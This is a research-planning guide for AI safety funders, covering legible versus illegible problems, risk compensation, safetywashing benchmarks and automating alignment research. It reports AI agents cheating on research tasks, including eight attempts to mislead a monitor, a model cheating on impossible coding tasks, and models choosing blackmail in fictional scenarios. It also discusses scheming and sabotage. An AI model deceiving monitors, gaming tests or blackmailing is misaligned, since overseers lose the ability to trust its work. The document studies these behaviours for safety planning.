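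Counts like these depend heavily on definitions. If 100 people in a field of 1,000 clearly work on ambitious programmes and another 300 do work that some would include, the ambitious share is between 10% and 40%. In the worked example, programmes with a 30% chance of having enough time should get 59% of people, so they have too few under either definition. With a 15% chance they should get 26%, so whether they have too few people or too many depends on the definition.

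On the narrow count, a funder who can pay for twenty more people should put them all on ambitious programmes. If there is a 30% chance of having enough time, one more person on those programmes would add about 3.6 times as much as one more on quick techniques. If the chance is 15%, they would add about 1.8 times as much. Twenty people would raise the ambitious share from 10% to about 12%, so the last would add nearly as much as the first. The calculation assumes that the programmes can use newcomers, which the funder should check first.

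## Checking whether a partial fix brings dangerous deployment forward

After dividing up the work, a planner still has to check whether any project could backfire. Suppose a company is holding back a model because it sometimes helps people who want to build weapons. If researchers fix that fault, the company can release the model this month instead of next year. Any other dangerous faults in the model would then reach the public sooner too, including ones nobody at the company has noticed.

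### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, turned this worry into a general argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders probably won't deploy an AI system while they know a serious problem remains unsolved, but they may well deploy one with an illegible problem because they don't know they have a reason to wait.

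Wei Dai concludes that solving highly legible problems has low or even negative value because, like work on capabilities, it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution.

When readers asked for legible problems that actually delay releases, he mentioned models that say they want to wipe out humanity and models that help terrorists on request. He left illegible examples out of the essay because most readers would dismiss them, but he later published a list. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the possibility that AI will favour attackers over defenders, people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if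 they are to help with safety research. Leaders can see that a model writes bad code, but may not notice that it reasons badly about what is worth doing.

On this view, a project can start out useful and become harmful. Suppose a team spends two years convincing leaders that models can fake good behaviour in tests. Once leaders refuse to release a model that does this, a quick fix for faking could lead them to release it sooner, before they understand its other problems. Wei Dai thinks researchers should change direction at that point.

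### Whether leaders would really wait

One commenter called the weak point the "halt assumption", the belief that leaders will stop if they can see an unsolved problem. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. OpenAI later released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

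Wei Dai responded by narrowing the claim to problems that are likely to delay deployment. The logic still holds, but the argument covers fewer projects. For example, one commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. If that is right, improving the specification makes the model safer without changing its release date.

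Legibility also varies by degree and by audience. A company's safety staff may understand a problem that its chief executive has only heard of and that legislators don't know about. Another commenter argued that working on a partly legible problem is a good way to make it more legible. Even failed work can help. If researchers repeatedly fail to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, those failures are evidence for a more cautious policy.

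Other commenters objected to the advice about where to work. One thought the best time to work on a dangerous problem is when it is most legible, just before AI becomes dangerously capable, because researchers can then demonstrate it and test remedies. Wei Dai's comparison assumes that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, but they often aren't. Another commenter worried that the essay would draw scarce researchers towards questions that are obscure because they don't matter much. Funders can guard against this by asking researchers to explain plausibly how an illegible problem could lead to catastrophe.

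The researcher John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He is suspicious of any argument that a good change is bad because people will respond badly to it. He worries more that fixes for legible problems make illegible ones worse, and his main example is training on human feedback. If raters reward answers that look right, a model may learn to produce convincing answers with faults the raters can't see. This could happen whether or not the fix affects the release date, so a planner should check for it separately.

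### How likely waiting has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the halt assumption. Suppose a model has a legible problem that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if nobody solves it, and an illegible problem whose risk is 10% now but will fall to 5% in a year because some researchers are working on it. A team can fix the legible problem today. If it doesn't, somebody else will within the year.

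If the developer deploys now with both problems unsolved, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

| What the developer would do without the fix | Risk without the fix | Risk with the fix | Effect of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 5% | 10% | 5 points more risk |
| Deploy now | 28% | 10% | 18 points less risk |

The fix raises the average risk only if the chance of waiting is above 18/(18 + 5), or about 78%. In the planning scenarios, if AI can do most AI research within five years, there is a 20% chance that developers or governments accept a delay of a year or more. At that chance, the average risk without the fix is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 28%, or 23.4%, so the fix cuts the risk by more than half.

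Other assumptions change the break-even point a lot.

| Change to the example | Chance of waiting above which the fix does harm |
|---|---|
| No change | 78% |
| The wait is three months, and the illegible risk falls only to 8.75% | 94% |
| The illegible risk is 30% now and 10% in a year | 41% |
| The fix halves the legible risk, and the developer treats the problem as solved | 39% |
| Nobody works on the illegible problem during the wait | None; the fix never does harm |

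The half-fix matters most for a plan built on partial solutions. It leaves a 10% legible risk alongside the 10% illegible one, for a total of 19%. That lowers the risk by only 9 percentage points if the developer would have deployed anyway, and raises it by 14 points if the developer would have waited. So before paying for a partial fix, a funder should find out whether the developer would still treat the problem as unsolved.

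The last row shows that a delay helps only if somebody uses it to study the illegible problem. Otherwise, a company that spends the year improving its product is no safer at the end than if it had deployed with the fix today.

These calculations cover a single developer. If a rival has the same problems and deploys during the year, the first developer achieves little by waiting. Suppose three developers each have an independent 90% chance of waiting, and any one deployment would create the whole risk. The chance that all three wait is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so an early fix that all of them can use is still worth having. A fix brings deployment forward only if it removes the last obstacle. If a developer is waiting for three problems to be solved, solving the first doesn't immediately change the date.

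Wei Dai's preferred alternative, showing leaders problems they have missed, depends just as much on the assumption that leaders will halt deployment over problems they can see. If they deploy despite those problems, showing them another won't delay deployment. So a planner who thinks leaders are unlikely to wait has less reason both to fear quick fixes and to expect much from warning leaders. Warnings could still help by drawing researchers and money to a neglected problem.

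The evidence suggests that developers rarely wait a year. Amodei considered even Anthropic's six-week delay long. So in a close race, most fixes for legible problems probably do more good than harm. The concern that such fixes bring dangerous deployment forward is stronger if governments secure a long pause, because developers might then restart as soon as the problems named in the agreement are solved.

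### Safety work that also improves capabilities

A safety technique can speed up dangerous AI by making AI more useful, even if no developer is holding back. The main test case is training on human feedback, often called RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't study a basic method's failures until somebody has built it, and that more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same parts. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF soon anyway, and that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

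A critic in the comments thought this was far too low. He credited human feedback with most of the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface. He added that people had underestimated language models and would soon have found out how good they were anyway.

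The two then tried to agree on the size of the effect. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic replied that the $10 billion was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment, so its effect might be three to five times as large. He also thought there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

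He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly at launch that he considered it commercially unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without human feedback. If the guess was right, the alternatives to human feedback were worse than Christiano had claimed.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much risk those lost weeks add. If the illegible risk falls by 5 percentage points a year, losing four weeks adds about 0.4 points. Losing twenty weeks, five times Christiano's upper estimate, adds about 1.9 points. Training on human feedback would then be worth its side effects if it lowered the total risk by more than the lost weeks added. Both estimates are guesses, Christiano was defending his own work, and nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. But a planner can still use them to compare the side effect on capabilities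 with the benefit, so the side effect alone isn't enough reason to reject a partial fix.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety tests measure anything different from capability. For dozens of models from 2024 and earlier, the researchers combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, then checked how closely safety test results followed that score. In the table, 100% means that a safety test ranks chat models in the same order as their capability, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

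| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
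| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so researchers learned little from the first four tests that an ordinary capability test wouldn't have shown. A company could train a larger model, score better on these tests and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". The correlation also depended on the choice of measure. One measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had 20.1%.

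Scores on later tests, which mostly measure what models do instead of what they know, track capability much less closely. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's actual lives, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus scored 0.71 points higher on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concluded that training aimed at safety made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have, and that this was a reason for cautious optimism.

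*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). Adding newer models shrank the correlation to −0.16, but the data can't show whether the relationship really changed.

For funders, these studies suggest that the next model won't automatically be safer, so paying for safety work can help. Because the studies compare different models, they don't show whether a particular technique affects capability. To find that out, researchers should apply the technique to one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two copies on safety and ordinary tasks.

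### Taking more risk because a system seems safer

Risk compensation is when people take more risk because they feel protected. For instance, a company that installs a monitor might let its coding agent change live systems that the agent could previously only read. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback may already have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

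In an extreme case, the extra risk cancels the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of competition in which every company learns how to make its AI safer, but the systems in use several years later may be as dangerous as before.

A reply to *Notes on risk compensation* points out that a partial fix can bring dangerous deployment forward only under "meaningful restraint", when developers are holding back a lot for safety. If they are already going as fast as they can, a safety fix can't speed them up and is purely good. According to the reply, developers probably weren't restraining themselves this way and might never do so. A few delays since then show that they now hold back somewhat, but not much. Modeling Cooperation similarly expects less risk compensation from companies that are already close to the best performance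 the technology allows.

Bargaining inside a company can also work against compensation. Redwood Research describes developers who will make concessions to safety-minded staff up to some cost limit. If a new monitor costs half as much as the old one, the staff can ask for another safeguard without exceeding that limit, which may make the company safer than the monitor alone would.

The rule that decides when a company may deploy also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a limit on risk with fixed development dates. A limit on risk keeps the permitted danger the same while the delay adjusts, whereas under fixed dates the risk depends on how productive safety research is.

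Suppose a company's measured risk would fall to 2% in twelve months, but a new technique halves the risk at every point, so it reaches 2% in six months instead. If the company's policy is to deploy at 2%, it deploys six months earlier with the same measured risk. If it has to wait twelve months regardless, the measured risk falls to 1%. The difference matters more if there are illegible problems, because the 2% doesn't include them and the company has had six months less to find them. A planner who wants a fix to reduce risk should therefore prefer a minimum testing period, or lower the risk limit when the fix is ready.

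Users can also compensate by checking less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, worried that people lose their suspicion and end up trusting AI systems for everything because the systems are nearly accurate.

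In an invented example, a model makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 1,000 tasks and a human reviewer catches 90% of them, so one gets through. A safety fix cuts the mistakes to 4, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half, so two get through. In this case, the fix does harm if the reviewer catches less than 75% of the remaining mistakes.

The experiment doesn't show how common this is, because it measured overreliance on AI suggestions rather than the effect of adding a safeguard. The problem is also partly avoidable. The report suggests giving people accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly about its output. A company can plant known mistakes before and after it introduces a safeguard, and see whether its reviewers still catch them.

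### Treating a passed test as proof of safety

Passing a test can make a model look safer than it is, even if the test is sound. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests. If it then does 10,000 tasks a day, it will misbehave in about 100 of them.

Many tests are also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a test in which a model labels 571 records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model labels correctly with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although they could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

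AgentHarm, another test they examined, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent that tries and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses, though a more capable successor might succeed. Tests can also disagree. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result. A company that wanted to advertise its model as safe could choose a test on which the model scored well.

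Wang and colleagues don't think that disagreement makes the tests invalid, because the tests measure different things. They recommend publishing each score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. They also learned how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, high scores on one test seemed to go with low scores on another, but the pattern disappeared with 18 models.

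Testing less would be a mistake, since a company without tests would have to rely on its impressions. Independent reviewers have found serious errors in several widely cited benchmarks, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* takes the corrections as a sign that the field is maturing. Bowman's check on audits, trying to build a dangerous model that passes, would also work for benchmarks, and benchmark developers should publish the result with the scores.

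### Questions to ask before funding a project

A funder can put these questions to a project's leaders and the developer that would use the result. The right-hand column lists what to watch for once the work is under way.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern | Later sign of the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is a developer holding back a release because of this problem? | Yes, and it is the last problem on the developer's list | The release moves forward as soon as the fix is ready |
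| Would all the leading developers wait, and who would use the time? | They would wait a year or more, with a team studying less legible problems | That team loses its staff, its compute or its access to the model |
| How much of the problem would remain? | About half, but the developer would treat it as solved | The developer stops tracking the problem |
| Would the technique make models more useful? | Yes, and there is little evidence that it makes them safer | Product teams adopt it, but tests of harmful behaviour show no improvement |
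| What would people do if they felt safer? | Give the model more permissions or review less of its work | Reviewers miss more planted mistakes |
| Which dangerous models could still pass the test? | Nobody has tried to find out | The developer calls a model safe because of one score |

A project may still be worth funding even if the answer is worrying. If a fix would remove the last obstacle to a release, the funder could ask the developer to promise before work starts that it will spend some of the time saved on other checks. The funder could also pay a second team to look for illegible problems. Withholding a finished fix makes sense only if the funder is confident that every leading developer would wait, and a funder will rarely have good grounds for that.

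A developer that brings a release forward after a partial fix may be responding to a rival's recent launch of a similar model rather than to the fix. To tell the difference, the funder can ask the developer, before the project begins, to write down its planned release date and its reasons for waiting until then. If the date later changes, the funder can check which of those reasons no longer apply.

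## Deciding what to leave to AI researchers

AI systems already do some safety research, and a planner who expects them to do much more has a reason to delay ambitious work. People could use quick techniques to make the first capable AI researchers trustworthy, and those systems could then do the ambitious work much faster. In that case, a five-year programme that starts today may add little. But a planner who counts on this and is wrong will have no programme and perhaps no time to start one.

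### The argument for waiting

In his 2025 essays, Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, from its safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build safely. A developer avoids disaster by keeping the frontier inside the range. That becomes harder once AI systems help build their successors. If these systems speed up capability research while safety research still depends on a few people, the frontier will probably move outside the range.

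In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith recommends aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

He compares this with a plan in which people alone work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. If people could manage that, they could also build an alignment MVP, since a weaker system should be no harder to align. The reverse may not be true. People might be able to build the MVP and then, with its help, solve a problem they couldn't have solved alone. Even if both routes would work, the one through the MVP is probably faster. (A critic could object that building the MVP is nearly as hard as the whole problem. Carlsmith doubts it, because he expects superintelligence to bring difficulties of its own.)

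### What has to go right

For the plan to work, people have to be able to judge the AI systems' research. The systems must also not sabotage it, or people must be able to get good work out of them anyway. Finally, somebody has to provide enough time, computing power and staff.

Some types of research are easier for people to judge than others. The easiest to judge is research that tries to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers test ideas with experiments or check them with mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as working out what it means for a system to have a goal, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

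Carlsmith wants to automate the experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can use the system to reproduce those results. A checking method that works there might also help people judge alignment arguments they can't assess on their own.

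People can study the AI system as well as its output. A reviewer who knows a colleague is honest only has to look for ordinary mistakes, whereas a saboteur would hide faults where the reviewer is unlikely to look. So it matters a great deal whether the first AI researchers are scheming. Carlsmith thinks they may well not be scheming if powerful AI comes soon and developers build it much like current models. If they are, he would use them only temporarily, and only for work that people can check very strictly.

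Some of the work can't wait for AI researchers. People can't rely on them to prove their own trustworthiness, so people and weaker AI systems have to do that part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it mostly requires more experiments like the current ones and no major conceptual breakthrough.

### Ten failures with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents can do the most measurable kind of safety research. The work came partly from Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured).

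Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had found, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the other four.

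Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives a score of 20%, but closing 40% on one and none on the other gives zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

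For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in longer conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of these failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

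Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably helped. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by two points (an invented figure), the top one would look about five points better than it was. The strongest researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the 28 who took part.

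In another comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best methods. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher $150.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, they resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues could count only the cases they caught, and they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

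The most relevant test for Carlsmith's plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

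### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an Opus 4.8 agent a much less defined task. They took research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the agent to write a paper on each that was good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and full web access for each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

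The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or hand-picked datasets and gave them up too early. In the persona project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

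AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's designers were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, which the paper discloses as a possible bias. More capable models have appeared since both experiments.

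Still, the same model did well in one experiment and badly in the other. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt and could keep whatever worked. The agents in the other study had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. So a precise question may not be enough for today's agents. They also seem to need a reliable way to tell whether an answer is good.

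### What developers report about their own use of AI

Developers publish more impressive figures, but these come from their own measurements. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's figure for mid-2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher one. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

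The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of who chose the research question or judged the answer. Anthropic has also reported that human code review is now the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest remaining step limits how much a process can speed up. If review takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast (invented figures), the project goes only about 3.6 times as fast, and review then takes over 70% of the time. Doubling the speed of review too would raise the total speed-up to about 5.6 times.

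### Whether capability research would speed up more

AI could speed up both safety and capability research and still make the race more dangerous. For example, if safety research advanced half as fast as capability research, and AI then made safety research four times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, safety research would advance only a fifth as fast as capability research. These figures are also invented.

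A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives two reasons to expect this. A company can ultimately judge its capability research by revenue, but to judge alignment it has to rely on human judgment, which may be wrong. It can also recover from a failed capability experiment, whereas an alignment failure could be permanent.

Carlsmith replies that AI systems also cheat and flatter their users when they do capability research, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix those problems. Experimental safety research also often needs less computing power than capability research. These are good reasons to expect fast progress on failures that people can measure in a short test. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment much slower.

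### Mistakes that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if no AI system is scheming. The paper is mainly concerned with the overall judgement of whether the next model is safe. To make that judgement, researchers have to decide what test results imply about situations too dangerous to test. They also have to combine many results that may be wrong for the same reason.

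AI systems could make these mistakes harder to catch. If developers train them to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. The systems may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

A mistake shared by several papers can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten AI-written papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. The chance falls to about 0.02% if the results are independent, but only to about 11% if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and so count as one result.

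In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but a company that wrongly judges a model safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Human experts don't provide a reliable standard either. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who complained that people had argued for ten years about whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment.

One reply is that early AI researchers only need to match top human experts, and people can judge work at that level better than a superintelligence's work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also behaved fairly honestly. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which helper agents misreported results. But Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks.

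The reply is fairly convincing for single experiments but much weaker for the overall judgement, so people should probably keep making that judgement themselves, based on a few results they can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training AI systems to condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results, which would make this easier.

### Whether a company in a race would use AI for safety

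Even trustworthy AI researchers won't help with safety if their company assigns them to build its next model. In Gan's reference scenario, a laboratory gives capability research ten times as much computing power as safety research. If it divided its AI researchers the same way, safety research would fall further behind capability research as those AI researchers improved.

Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to this. He thinks developers simply have to commit the resources, and that they also have to slow down, because a rushed burst of automated safety research during very fast AI progress would itself be dangerous.

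Low cost helps outsiders a little. At $4 an hour each, a hundred agents working day and night for a month would cost about $290,000 in model use, which many funders could pay, though the processors for their experiments would cost extra. But outsiders may not get access to the best systems. Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest model.

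A safety lead should therefore ask for a fixed share of AI labour and computing power for safety research before the systems are ready, when the company has less to give up by agreeing. The agreement could also include a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. If the company won't commit, the planner should assume that most of the AI labour will go to other work.

### How far this changes the division

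In the earlier example of a team of twenty, the quick technique had a weight of 0.10 and the ambitious programme 0.12, so twelve people worked on the programme. If AI researchers would finish the programme anyway, people's work on it adds much less.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that quick techniques make the first AI researchers trustworthy. If they do, there is a 60% chance that people can check the ambitious work, and then a 50% chance that the company gives it enough time and labour. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. If people's work on the programme counts only in the other 79% of cases, its weight falls to about 0.095 and its share of the team to 47%, or about nine people.

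Quick techniques are also somewhat more valuable because they help make the AI researchers trustworthy. If this raises the weight on quick techniques from 0.10 to 0.12, the programme gets about eight people.

Someone more optimistic, who gave each of the three steps a 90% chance, would put the combined chance at 73%. With the quick technique's weight left at 0.10, the programme would then get only two people. Few other assumptions change the division this much, so a planner should estimate each step separately and distrust a general feeling that AI will solve the problem.

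### What people should do first

The argument matters even more for choosing tasks within a programme than for choosing the size of the team. Suppose a programme needs two years of experiments that nobody can speed up and three years of other work that AI could do ten times as fast. Suppose also that trustworthy AI researchers become available in three years, and that the two parts can be done in either order but not at the same time.

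| What people do before AI researchers arrive | When the programme finishes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | After 5.3 years |
| The work that AI could speed up | After 5 years |
| The long experiments, then some of the other work | After 3.2 years |

Three years of human work brings the result forward by more than two years if spent on the long experiments, but by less than four months if spent on the wrong part. One such experiment might follow a model through months of further training to see whether a safety fix lasts.

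People should also state problems precisely and build ways to check the answers. Chen and colleagues' agents needed benchmarks that people had chosen and validated, so they could not have worked on a failure that nobody had measured. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to practise checking. In one, non-experts use AI to judge research that an expert can grade. In the other, one team uses an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and a second team tries to find them.

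| Ambitious programme | What AI researchers could do later | What people should do now |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding of a network | Search for methods that do better on strict tests | Improve the tests and make them hard to cheat |
| Mathematical guarantees | Look for proofs that a computer can check | Define the harm and describe the world accurately |
| Theory of how goals form | Run and analyse many small training experiments | Write down rival predictions and start the slowest experiments |

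The argument most favors work on the theory of how goals form, because before developers rely on AI researchers, they need to know whether an AI system that does well on work they can check will also do well on work they can't. It weakens the case for large teams that search for proofs or try one interpretability method after another, and for some quick techniques. If a failure already has good benchmarks, a company could have agents search for a training fix today and move its own staff to failures that nobody can measure yet.

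However, the rule doesn't justify closing whole programmes. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train AI systems on and few experts to grade their work. If everyone stopped doing theory for five years, fewer people would be able to recognise a good theory when an AI system produced one. Keeping a small team on each programme also provides some protection if the AI researchers turn out to be untrustworthy or their company uses them for something else.

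AI will also become able to do more of the tasks that only people can do now. Chen and colleagues already propose tools that would automatically turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark. A planner can find out which questions to delegate by using Kirgis and colleagues' method on a small scale. The team gives an agent a question whose answer they have found but not published, and the people who answered it grade the result. If they would have used the agent's work, they can give it the next question of that kind.

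## Revising the plan when rivals release or slow down

A division of staff depends on estimates that can change within weeks. A rival may release a stronger model, a monitor may stop working, or several companies may agree to slow down. A planner who waits until such an event happens to think about it will have to decide while executives want an answer and every project leader is asking for more people. It is better to write down triggers beforehand, each pairing an event that anyone on the team could recognise with a response the planner has already chosen.

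AI companies do something similar with their "if-then commitments", which are promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a specific dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing these while they are still rough, because research on AI risk could take decades to mature (*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*). He suggested that critics focus less on how rigorous the first version is and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. A planner's first triggers will also be partly wrong, so the list of triggers should include the doubts about each one.

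### Five triggers

| Trigger | Stop | Start | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a comparable model | Quick projects that can no longer be ready for the company's own release | Final work on techniques that are nearly finished | Ambitious programmes, and safeguards that cause no delay |
| A safety method fails its test | Any use of a model that depended on the method | Tests of other methods that share its assumptions, and a backup that doesn't | The failed cases, as material for new tests |
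| A serious incident | The kind of use that led to it | An investigation, and a test that would have caught it | Logs, and the investigators' time |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | The riskiest uses of that model | The safeguards chosen for that level | Staff and compute for safety work |
| Developers agree to slow down | Work whose only merit was speed | Long experiments and outside checks | Audits and monitors, in case the agreement fails |

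A trigger for a failed method needs a number. Suppose a planner decides to stop relying on a monitor if it catches fewer than 70 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. A monitor that really catches 75% would fall below 70 about one time in ten by bad luck. If the planner requires two failures on separate sets of attempts, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a hundred. (These figures are invented, and a serious incident should count the first time.)

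OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company responded when a model trained for long tasks, then in limited internal use, failed in ways earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. The order matters because a company that restores access first has much less reason to finish the tests.

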